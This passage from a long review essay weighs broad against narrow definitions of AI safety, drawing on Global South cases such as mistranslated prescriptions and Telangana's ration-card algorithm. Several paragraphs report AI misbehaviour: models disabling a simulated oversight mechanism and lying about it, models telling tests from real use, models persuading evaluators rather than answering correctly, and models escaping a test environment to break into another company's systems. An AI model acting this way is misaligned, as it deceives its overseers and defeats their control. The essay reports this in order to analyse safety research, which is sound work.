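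The review's most important limitation for low-resource settings is that it excluded any paper about a single narrow use. A study of how Google Translate handles hospital notes in Tigrinya could easily have been left out for that reason. The review is therefore good evidence that safety researchers study many technical problems, but not of how much they study harm in particular places.

Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that fixes for present systems will not work on superintelligent ones. She argues that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, as when engineers improved aircraft inspection by learning from failures. The comparison holds only if people survive the early failures, which defenders of the narrow definition doubt. Her proposal for a register of AI incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation, is useful whether or not the comparison holds. A nurse who spotted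 a dangerous AI translation could report it to the register, provided that somebody ran one in her country.

### Whether "safety" has come to cover too much

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to answering both papers, although they decline to defend a definition of their own. They draw on the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that words for harm tend to spread to new kinds of cases and to milder ones. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child, but now also covers the behaviour of adults at work and online.

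Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. AI safety has expanded beyond this to include systemic injustice, milder effects on mental wellbeing, and existential risk. The narrow definition is therefore no more the traditional meaning of "safety" than the broad one is. The mistranslated prescription and the screening tool fit the safety-science definition, since a wrong dose or a missed disease is the kind of bodily harm that safety engineers have long tried to prevent. The benefits algorithm is a less clear case, because the family suffers an injustice as well as hunger.

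Fearnley and Habli argue that a broader definition of safety can be useful. It may improve safety cases, because developers would have to state which harms they had considered and for whom. A safety case is a document in which developers use evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and place. But a broader definition can also leave a field with too much to do. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making America's workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and for retraining workers who lose their jobs.

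Harding and Kirk-Giannini can partly answer this, since they leave out legitimacy, justice and flourishing. But they list many kinds of harm without defining the term, so a broader reading of "harm" would also broaden the field. Albergotti's comparison works better as an argument about regulators than about researchers, because an agency that can punish companies needs clear limits on its powers, while vague boundaries do little damage to a research field.

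Either definition can help companies look safer than they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that, under the narrow one, developers will talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Fearnley and Habli see a risk that, under the broad one, a company will present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. *AI Safety: Necessary, but Insufficient and Possibly Problematic* (2024) warns that discriminatory systems, such as racist predictive policing, could flourish under the label "safe AI". A government could likewise correct the matching errors in its benefits software and call it safe, without asking whether software should make the decision at all. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, that question belongs to other fields.

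*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety should focus on harm that is happening now and falls disproportionately on marginalised communities. The broad definition includes such harm but gives it no special priority. Someone seeking money for safer translation in northern Ethiopia still has to show that the work would prevent more harm than other uses of the money, or that the people there have a particular claim to the money.

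## Safety defined as preventing catastrophe

On the narrow definition, AI safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm, mainly from the most capable systems. People who hold this view think that one danger differs enough from the others to need a field of its own. They can still think that a wrong dose or a cancelled food card matters. David Dalrymple and colleagues, whom Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote as examples of this view, say the AI safety problem is that sufficiently advanced systems "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently disempower it.

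Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, explains the reasoning. People control their future because they are better than anything else at the tasks needed to keep that control. Companies might build autonomous systems that are even better at those tasks and have goals that conflict with people's. If those systems did not obey, people might lose control of their future.

The narrow definition clearly applies only when the harm is huge and the system that causes it is very capable. Some harms meet only one of these conditions. For example, a crude program that ran a country's food aid could cause a famine, and a very capable chatbot could give one patient bad advice.

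### Scale and irreversibility

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes between disasters humanity could recover from and those it could not, and points out that nobody can learn from the second kind. If a hospital discovers that its translation tool has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides", it can stop using the tool. A patient may already have died, but the discovery still benefits other patients, which would be impossible after human extinction.

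The argument from scale is usually put in terms of expected harm. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. Testing clinical tools on local patients has a 50% chance of preventing 400 deaths, so it prevents 200 on average. The value of research on keeping control of advanced AI depends on three numbers:

expected deaths prevented = chance of catastrophe × share of that risk removed × number of people killed

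If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the results are as follows.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk removed | Expected deaths prevented | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 | Control research |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 800 | Control research |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 80 | Clinical testing |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 | Clinical testing |

These figures are invented to show what the ranking depends on. The two projects are equal when the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the share of that risk the control research removes, is one in 40 million. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% should therefore prefer the control research if it removes more than one part in 400,000 of the risk.

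Two further assumptions can reverse the order. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and a funder who counted them and put the total loss at 80 billion lives would prefer control research in every row. Control research might also increase the risk, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. If it had a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit would fall by four-fifths. The 800 in the second row would become 160, below the figure for clinical testing.

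Nobody can measure these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. A sceptic can fairly object that the calculation puts a number on a guess, but a funder who ignores the risk is also guessing, in effect, that its probability is close to zero.

A more serious difficulty is that the calculation ranks projects but doesn't define a field. A funder who accepted the broad definition could make the same calculation. Scale and irreversibility do support a different way of working, in which researchers start before the first disaster and can't judge their success by counting past injuries.

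### Dangers that grow with capability

The better argument for a separate field is that its central problem gets worse as AI improves, whereas most translation errors become rarer. On OpenAI's translated exam, GPT-5 gave half as many wrong answers in Yoruba as GPT-4o. But a system that pursued a goal of its own would become more dangerous if it got better at planning and persuasion. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about misuse, arguing that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

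Developers can give a system the wrong goal without noticing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The imaginary screening tool also fails because of a distribution shift, but it loses its skill in the new setting, whereas the agent could still find its way around and used that skill to pursue the wrong goal.

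In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find such loopholes. In a laboratory test, models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in testing may not continue after release.

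Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give a rough measure of the trend in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They ranked models released in 2024 and 2025 by their scores on two knowledge exams and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on other tests. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. More knowledgeable models tended to do better at simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

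The second figure comes from only 21 models, and small samples can mislead. In the same study, two safety tests appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

Some ordinary failures do not diminish as AI becomes more capable either. A more capable model would not correct the flaws in Jordan's cash-aid formula, and a mistranslation is harder to spot when it is more fluent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that many supposed catastrophes are larger versions of familiar social harms, such as AI undermining democratic elections until people permanently lose political power.

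Defenders of the narrow definition can answer that auditors can investigate these failures without being deceived. An auditor who runs the same family through Jordan's formula twice will get the same result, but a model that can detect an audit may behave differently once it is over, and ordinary testing gives little protection against that. This is a good reason for some researchers to specialise in deception and evasion. However, the argument doesn't apply to every catastrophe, since a terrorist who wanted help making a pathogen would need an obedient system.

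It is also unclear how close the danger is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because AI agents lost track of long tasks. But the length of the tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would more than triple in a year, so the judgement may already be out of date.

### Who already deals with faulty tools

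Another argument for the narrow definition is based on the division of labour. A health regulator can ban an unreliable program from hospitals, and an aid agency can pay for interpreters. India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck its cancelled food cards. None of these institutions is responsible for stopping a developer from losing control of a model. The few people who know how to work on that problem should therefore focus on it and leave faulty tools to institutions that have dealt with faulty products for decades.

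In many countries those institutions are weak. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues wrote in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) that they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. They expected little change soon, because expertise and money were scarce and there were many other priorities. Many of these countries also lack data protection laws or struggle to apply the ones they have. Even a working regulator may not act, as when Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that Penda's AI assistant fell outside its remit.

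A country without a capable regulator needs one, since a specialist in model deception can't inspect a clinic in Kisumu or order a ministry to compensate anyone. But this division of labour fails if a foundation pays only for work on catastrophic risk and no government or development agency pays for the regulator, because the regulator's share of the work is then left undone.

These weak institutions also affect catastrophic risk. Abungu and colleagues doubt that Southern governments could protect their people from dangerous advanced AI through domestic rules alone. If a government banned an online system, users could get round the ban with a virtual private network, which hides where they are connecting from, and the data centres running the system might be abroad. People in such countries may lack adequate protection from ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones.

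### A word that covers everything

Defenders of this definition also worry that "AI safety" would become too vague if it covered every harm from AI. A young researcher advised to work on AI safety would not know which problems to study, and a government could promise to improve it without committing to anything specific.

Some researchers use a narrower name. Ngo writes about "AGI safety", meaning the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take this as a sign that he accepts the narrow definition and means the field others call AI safety. Samuel Bowman, in a 2022 guide to the field, used the two terms interchangeably while accepting that "AI safety" was vague enough to have other meanings. This shows a demand for a narrower term, but not that dilution created it, since a writer may say "AGI safety"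 simply because AGI is the subject.

The tests that researchers give to models are better evidence that "safety" already means too many things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 of them. Tests of the same ability generally ranked models in a similar order, but tests labelled with the same safety concept did not. Wang and colleagues likewise found that three safety tests ranked the same 18 models differently. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the best of the 18 at not completing harmful tasks and the worst at recognising harmless records as harmless, which it did only 4% of the time. A hospital buying a model for its high safety score would therefore need to know which test the score came from.

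Restricting the word "safety" to catastrophes wouldn't clear up this confusion. The three tests that Wang and colleagues compared cover misuse, hijacked agents and recognising risky behaviour, and none concerns mistranslation or poor countries. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also warns that low agreement between tests doesn't prove they are bad, since a safety concept may have several dimensions.

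People can also find the right specialists when a field has a broad name. "Medicine" covers every disease, and patients still find cardiologists because cardiologists have their own name. People who work on catastrophic risk could have one too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object even to this, saying that their case applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its label. They go too far, because a specialism can have its own name and still share methods with related fields. Harm is more likely if funders and ministers treat the specialism as the whole of safety.

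### Progress that would have happened anyway

The last argument, from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), is that safety research should produce "differential" progress, meaning that it improves safety by more than general advances in AI would have. The paper's title refers to presenting a general improvement in AI as a safety improvement.

To check whether a safety test was open to this, they first put the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of ability onto a common scale. They then found the single combination of those scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and used it to give each model a capabilities score. Finally, they compared this with the model's result on a safety test:

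capabilities correlation = rank correlation, across models, between the capabilities score and the safety score

A correlation below 40% counted as low. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models were less safe.

| What the test rewards | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
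| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% |
| Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Resisting tricks that people write to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. The companion post, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, advises researchers to "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale", meaning larger models and more computing power.

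The criterion doesn't match the narrow definition of safety. Several tests of social bias meet it, although people often place bias outside AI safety. It excludes two tests used in research on supervising superhuman systems, a central concern of the narrow field. Defenders of the narrow definition who adopt the criterion therefore have to count some social harms as safety problems and give up some of their preferred measures.

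Language gaps can also count as either capability or safety problems, depending on the measure. Exam scores in Yoruba rise as models improve, so a company that presented the rise as safety progress would be safetywashing. Ren and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure that mixes calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

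A raw score in Yoruba has the same defect as the Brier score, because it mixes skill in Yoruba with general ability. A better measure compares mistakes across languages. GPT-4o gave about 2.4 times as many wrong answers in Yoruba as in French, and GPT-5 about 1.9 times as many. Two models are too few for a correlation, but they show that most of a relative gap can remain while scores in both languages rise.

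Safeguards look more like a problem separate from general ability. The small adjustment that made models safer in ten languages left their general ability unchanged, as differential progress requires. It is less clear whether cultural knowledge is also a separate problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Repeating the study on newer models would show whether the gap is closing without special effort.

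Later work has made the criterion look less stable. Wang and colleagues examined a test in which models classify an AI agent's past actions as safe or unsafe. The share of harmless cases that models correctly labelled harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on one of the knowledge exams among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. By this standard, a problem could move in or out of AI safety because researchers tested eleven more models. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

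The criterion also doesn't account for how long a problem takes to go away. Suppose mistranslations injure 1,000 patients this year and better models halve the number every year. The total would approach 2,000. A medical glossary that halved each year's injuries from the start would prevent about 1,000 of them, even though the problem was already going away.

Ren and colleagues would prefer that safety researchers work on flaws that will remain in future models. That is sensible advice for experts in the internal workings of models, who are scarce. It has little relevance to a Tigrinya linguist, who could compile the glossary but probably couldn't do those experts' research.

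### Advanced AI as a Southern concern

Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI governance research group, has argued with several co-authors that people in the Global South have particular reasons to worry about catastrophe. Critics sometimes treat this worry as a preoccupation of rich countries.

In their 2024 paper, Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers from systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable work. Companies could automate the services they now buy from countries with cheap labour. Foreign powers that already supply drones to warring groups could supply better weapons. A dictator could rely on machines that were less likely than soldiers to refuse an order. People might be easier to manipulate where they trust AI more, and one survey found higher trust in India, Brazil and South Africa. Western values built into the systems could push aside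 local ones. A system whose goals conflicted with human values could cause mass death or even extinction. They add that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in the traditions of many communities in the South.

This is a strong answer to the idea that only comfortable people are free to think about advanced AI, but it gives less support to the narrow definition of safety. Mass death is a catastrophe by any definition and a war could be one, but the loss of a culture's influence is the kind of social harm that the narrow definition usually leaves out. All six dangers stem from the capability of future systems.

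Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, focus more on catastrophe, arguing that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could help determine whether a global disaster happens. Developers might employ people there to rate models' answers during training, or train dangerous models in data centres or on supercomputers there. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. Local programmers could also adapt powerful models that developers had released openly. Governments in the Global South have shaped international rules before, for instance by insisting that public health should come before drug patents.

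The 2023 paper also shows that a narrow focus need not be dismissive. It says that preventing AI harms to local communities will be important in any event, then explains that its subject is different. The practical difficulty is that governments have limited attention. The 2024 paper recommends that they appoint expert groups on highly capable AI in particular, while acknowledging that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already consume much of their focus and resources. A health ministry with two people who understand AI would have to choose between this work and preventing local harms.

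### Structural harm under a safe label

Deepak P., of Queen's University Belfast, fears that talk of safety will protect harmful systems. In *AI Safety*, he takes the everyday meaning of "safety" to be that nothing unexpected or undesirable visibly happens. He imagines software that rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to her race or gender. The program has not crashed and nobody has hacked it. She would have to prove discrimination, but the software gives no reason for its decision, so the harm stays hidden and the system can pass as safe.

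His remedy is openness, by which he means publishing a system's code and training data, stating the objectives built into it, and justifying each decision. If the decision had been justified in advance, Bismillah Bee in Hyderabad could have disputed the false match before her family lost its food card.

The criticism concerns how governments and companies spoke about safety in 2023, and it applies only partly to the narrow definition. Someone who reserves "AI safety" for catastrophes is assigning Telangana's software to another subject, not calling it safe. But other people may misunderstand the word. A minister could announce that a system had passed its safety tests when the tests covered only help with weapons and attempts to escape control. Calling them "tests for catastrophic risk" would avoid the misunderstanding without hindering the research.

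Deepak P. also believes that the fashion for AI safety has already weakened regulation. He notes that "safety" in the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act mostly meant the safety of people, whereas the European Parliament wrote in a December 2023 press release about ensuring that AI "is safe". However, one sentence in a press release is weak evidence that lawmakers had stopped caring about people.

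### The narrow definition and the four cases

None of the four cases directly qualifies as an AI safety problem under the narrow definition. The mistranslated prescription injures one patient. The screening tool could injure thousands if a whole country adopted it, but doctors could discover the errors and the country would recover. Neither case depends on an AI system that has its own goals or is unusually capable.

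The benefits algorithm comes closest to catastrophic scale, since software like Telangana's can affect households across a whole state, but matching names and addresses is old technology. If such a program caused a famine, a definition based only on the size of the harm would include it, while one that also required advanced AI would not. Defenders of the narrow definition rarely have to choose between these versions, because the disasters they have in mind involve both large-scale harm and advanced AI.

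A disease that no AI tool can recognise might kill 100 people a year in each of 1,000 districts. Those 100,000 deaths would be a catastrophe if they happened in one place on one day. The narrow definition of safety would still exclude them, because the disease causes the deaths and no AI system does. But "catastrophic" can describe either a single event or a total, and many small harms that AI does cause could add up to a large total.

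The four cases could otherwise enter the narrow field only indirectly, if failures like these made a larger disaster more likely.

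## Whether safety lies in the model or in the place where it is used

The broad and narrow definitions differ on how large a harm must be to count. A separate dispute is about where to look for the danger. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva, that when countries agree on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety travels with the technology. In July 2026, after the meeting, Liz Orembo (2026) of the African policy institute Research ICT Africa objected in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is.

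### Model risk and deployment risk

Model risk comes from what an AI model is able or inclined to do, such as deceiving people or helping someone build a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from the interaction between a model, the institution using it and the people affected. Orembo's examples of deployment risk include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that people can't realistically refuse, and automated welfare with no means of appeal. She thinks model risks deserve serious attention, but says the systems already threatening livelihoods in countries with weak institutions are far more ordinary.

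Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. A system is safe in a particular place only if using it there does not expose people to a serious risk of harm.
2. That risk depends on the model, but also on who uses it and whether anyone can catch and correct its mistakes.
3. Working courts, regulators, electricity and a free press help people to catch and correct mistakes, and some countries have much less of these than others.
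4. Safety tests of the most advanced models examine the model and leave out these surroundings.
5. A model can therefore pass every such test and still be unsafe in some of the places where people use it.
6. AI safety work should prevent unsafe use, so it should cover deployment risks as well as model risks.

A model can clearly pass its tests and still be unsafe in some places. The proper scope of AI safety work is more contentious, since defenders of the narrow definition can agree that a welfare program is unsafe and still think the welfare ministry should handle it. Orembo's best answer is that governments and companies already offer safety rules to the whole world. She writes that a transparency report can work where the surrounding institutions "convert disclosure into consequences". A company that publishes its system's error rate might face a lawsuit in one country and nothing in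 another. People who promote such rules internationally need to know whether the rules work in both countries.

A simple calculation shows how much the surroundings can matter:

families wrongly cut off = households checked × error rate × share of errors nobody corrects in time

Suppose benefits software checks 100,000 households. The figures are invented.

| Setting | Error rate | Errors corrected in time | Families wrongly cut off |
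|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals work | 1% | 95% | 50 |
| Appeals rarely work | 1% | 5% | 950 |
| Appeals rarely work, better software | 0.5% | 5% | 475 |
| Appeals work, but officials trust the better software more | 0.5% | 85% | 75 |

The same software leaves 19 times as many families cut off where appeals rarely work as where they work. Halving its error rate only where appeals rarely work would still leave more than nine times as many families cut off there. More accurate software could even make things worse if officials came to trust it so much that they stopped listening to complaints.

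### The principle in safety engineering

Orembo's argument resembles an older one about aircraft and factories. In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a model of accidents in which safety emerges from the interactions between people, technology and their environment. She later built a method of hazard analysis on this model, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts that method so that developers can use it for AI.

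Leveson argues that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) illustrates both points. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Face recognition can be highly accurate and still help a malicious government persecute a minority.

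A part can also be safe in one system and deadly in another. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner needed little further proof because it had worked well in a military tanker. As *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts, the airliner's version differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A company that sells a screening tool to a clinic in Kisumu based on tests in Boston makes much the same argument as Boeing.

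In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the principle into a scheme for testing AI. They proposed evaluating what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects wider society. For the mistranslated prescription, a tester would first measure how often the tool mistranslates a dose, which is all that a test of the model alone would cover. The tester would then watch whether nurses notice the errors, and find out whether hospitals that adopt the tool stop employing interpreters.

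Some people go further and deny that safety is a property of models. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) summarises the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting. The reply is right, because the small adjustment that made open models refuse more harmful requests in ten languages would help people wherever they used the model, but no change to a model could have given families in Telangana a hearing.

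*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names the two kinds of work. "Downstream" safety assesses a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. "Upstream" safety deals with properties of a frontier model that matter in any context, such as an ability to evade human control. The engineering approach can serve both. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's method to the loss of control over AI, so a person can accept the whole approach and still care mainly about catastrophe.

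### The benefits algorithm as an engineering failure

A safety engineer would begin with the loss to prevent, which in Telangana was an eligible family going without subsidised food, and then look for the hazard. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The state should be one that designers can rule out. In Telangana, the hazard was that a false match could cancel a family's card before anyone had checked the match. False matches themselves don't qualify, because software of this kind will always make some.

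Leveson then sets out four conditions that must hold for anyone in charge of a process to keep it safe. The table applies them to Telangana. Much of the evidence comes from *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, by The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, and from Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*, which reports what lawyers told the court.

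| Condition for safe control | What was missing in Telangana |
|---|---|
| A goal that includes a safety limit | The state took pride in the subsidies it saved, and had no effective rule against cancelling unchecked cards |
| The power to correct mistakes, and its use | Officials sided with the software against the claimant |
| Information about what is happening | Families had no hearing before they lost their cards, so officials did not hear of errors in time |
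| An accurate picture of the process | The state treated merged records as a "single source of truth" |

The accident was Bismillah Bee's loss of her family's card. More accurate matching would have prevented it, but so would a visit to her house. According to the Reporters' Collective, officials gave her another reason for refusal even after they accepted the error about the car.

The Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards and deal promptly with complaints, in a case that the activist S. Q. Masood brought after Telangana's High Court had declined to consider it. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) takes its title from the court's objection, which is also the safety rule that the system had lacked. But rechecking old cancellations does not remove the hazard, which would return if the state again let software cancel cards before they were checked.

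The case is hard to place in a division between countries with working institutions and countries without them. India's Supreme Court acted and journalists exposed the errors, but only after families had gone without food for years. Dobbe's own example comes from the Netherlands, which has strong courts and regulators. In the childcare benefits scandal there, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Orembo says she does not assume that rich countries have perfect institutions, and her argument depends only on a difference of degree.

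### An African agenda

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, try to turn similar concerns into a programme for governments. They define AI safety in three different ways. They first describe a scientific field concerned with the risks and harms of frontier models, from ethical and economic to existential. A footnote defines AI safety as preventing any unintended harm from AI. They then adopt a third definition, which concerns significant threats to the security of humanity and the environment. Telangana's software is not a frontier model, so only the broader definition in the footnote clearly covers it.

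For their list of risks, they borrow the three headings of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*.

| Type of risk | What they include for Africa |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Surveillance of political opponents, election disinformation, foreign influence, armed drones, fraud, online abuse of women |
| Malfunction | Tools that fail when the power does, and bias from foreign training data |
| Systemic | Loss of call-centre and other outsourced jobs, carbon emissions, water use, electronic waste |

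The evidence is uneven. Their figure of 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022 covers discarded electronics of every kind, and they do not estimate how much came from AI. They are more convincing on government capacity. In an international index, only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, though the data end in November 2023 and the number may well be higher now. They also report that 36 of Africa's 54 countries have data protection laws, but that enforcement remains a problem. Countries that have a law therefore often lack an office that can apply it.

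Their action plan has five parts:

- laws and policies that protect the human rights of the people most exposed to harm
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum, which would publish a report on risks and bargain jointly with technology companies

The early-warning system would monitor deepfakes and organised disinformation, so it would not detect a wrongly cancelled food card. The language tests could help with the mistranslated prescription if they included clinical sentences. The human rights proposals matter most for benefits software because they include legal safeguards and a say for affected communities, but the plan gives few details of how a family would get a decision reversed.

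### Views from other regions

Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, the series that Okolo introduced, offers no single alternative to the Western view of AI safety. In *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a Brookings discussion among five contributors to the series, Maia Levy Daniel said that Latin America has no clear definition of AI safety and that Spanish has no perfect translation of the term. Craig Ramlal wanted a broad definition for the Caribbean that included cultural misrepresentation, dependence on foreign systems and economic resilience. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, speaking about the Pacific, called AI safety a matter of governance and present damage, including data centres' use of water and power.

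The other two put more weight on advanced systems. Grace Chege, who works on AI governance in Africa, defined AI safety as preventing societal harm from frontier AI, including present risks that could grow. Jam Kraprayoon feared that such systems would help criminals in South-East Asia, where scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people. His proposals address both model risk and deployment risk. He wants safeguards that users cannot get round by switching to a low-resource language, and he wants people who know how local criminals operate to help design the tests.

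Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that the distinction matters politically, because treating risk as something inside a model shifts responsibility for it to the companies and technical experts who test models, and pushes aside questions about rights and compensation. One of their examples is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, but described several human decisions that had contributed. The incident therefore depended partly on how people had set up the test, even though it looks like pure model risk. It also depended on the models' ability to break in, so better governance is no reason to stop testing capabilities.

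### Whether AI caused the injury

Sceptics can reply to Orembo that the courts are at fault if a family goes hungry because no court will hear its appeal, and that the power grid is at fault if a patient dies because the electricity failed. On this view, Orembo is asking AI safety to take on the general problems of poor countries.

An injury can have more than one cause, as it did in Telangana. But some weakness in the surroundings contributes to almost every injury, so we need a limit on which weaknesses count as part of the AI system. Dobbe usefully suggests drawing the system's boundary around conditions that its designers can partly control. A power cut at a clinic where an AI tool sits unused is not an AI failure. But if the clinic had stopped training nurses to read scans because it had the tool, the same power cut would leave patients without the tool or a trained nurse. That harm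 would fall within the boundary, because whoever introduced the tool could have kept a manual backup.

Weak institutions are also a reason people turn to AI. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. Where institutions were already stretched, people used the models in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists. This made the possible benefits larger and the risks more severe, because someone with no lawyer gains more from a good answer but has nobody to catch a bad one. The interviews can't show how often people benefit or are harmed.

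The comparison with how eligibility was checked before AI still matters. The Pulitzer Center's copy of the Al Jazeera investigation includes a defence from Jayesh Ranjan, a senior Telangana official, that the old in-person checks were opaque and corrupt. If so, some eligible families probably lost food under the old system too, and it would be unfair to blame the software for every wrongful refusal. But the old system's faults would not justify cancelling cards without a check, since the state could have used the software to decide which households to visit.

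### Who should test in each place

A developer cannot test its system everywhere. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, made this point at the February 2026 event that Digital Watch transcribed. She praised careful evaluations designed with local communities, but said Microsoft would want them for thousands of languages and probably millions of cultural settings, and would need to repeat them as conditions changed. At one week per evaluation, one team would need about 19,000 years to complete a million.

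No single organization has to do them all, however. A health ministry that buys a screening tool needs to test it only in its own country, and knows far better than the developer which clinics lack a specialist. The developer could state which languages, patients and equipment it had tested the tool with, and correct or disclose the failures it knew about. The ministry could test the tool locally, make sure someone has the authority to overrule it, and give patients a way to complain. In his 2025 paper, Dobbe likewise argues that once developers know how a system fails in use, those failures are foreseeable, and that developers and deployers, not untrained users, have a duty to prevent them.

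Governments can write such duties into contracts. At the same event Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, called procurement an important lever for countries in the Global South. But a government without a capable regulator may also lack officials capable of buying these systems well. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, would therefore place the duty on development banks and foundations, which pay for many of the systems. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across the Global South in ten years, while researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They say no major funder requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They write for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in the remedy, but their count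 supports Orembo's claim that deployment risks go largely unmeasured.

A contract would have to guarantee access to the system and publication of the results, as well as a test. Amnesty International tried to audit Telangana's software but could not get access. Eticas audited a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk, and found that in practice it detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but it never became public.

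These duties do not help when nobody has bought anything. A nurse who opens a free translation website has no contract with its developer, and her hospital may not know that she uses it. In that case, only the developer can act. It could withdraw the language, but that would take the tool away from people who have nothing better. It could instead warn users that medical translations into Tigrinya are often wrong, which would do much less harm and would not require it to study every hospital.

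### Two meanings of "existential"

Orembo calls deployment risks "existential especially because of the nature of their slow violence". Slow violence is harm that builds up gradually and attracts little attention. A credit-scoring system that excludes a market trader may destroy her livelihood, but it is not an existential risk in the usual sense, which is a threat to humanity as a whole. Critics can fairly say that Orembo uses the word in a different sense but still draws on the urgency of the usual one.

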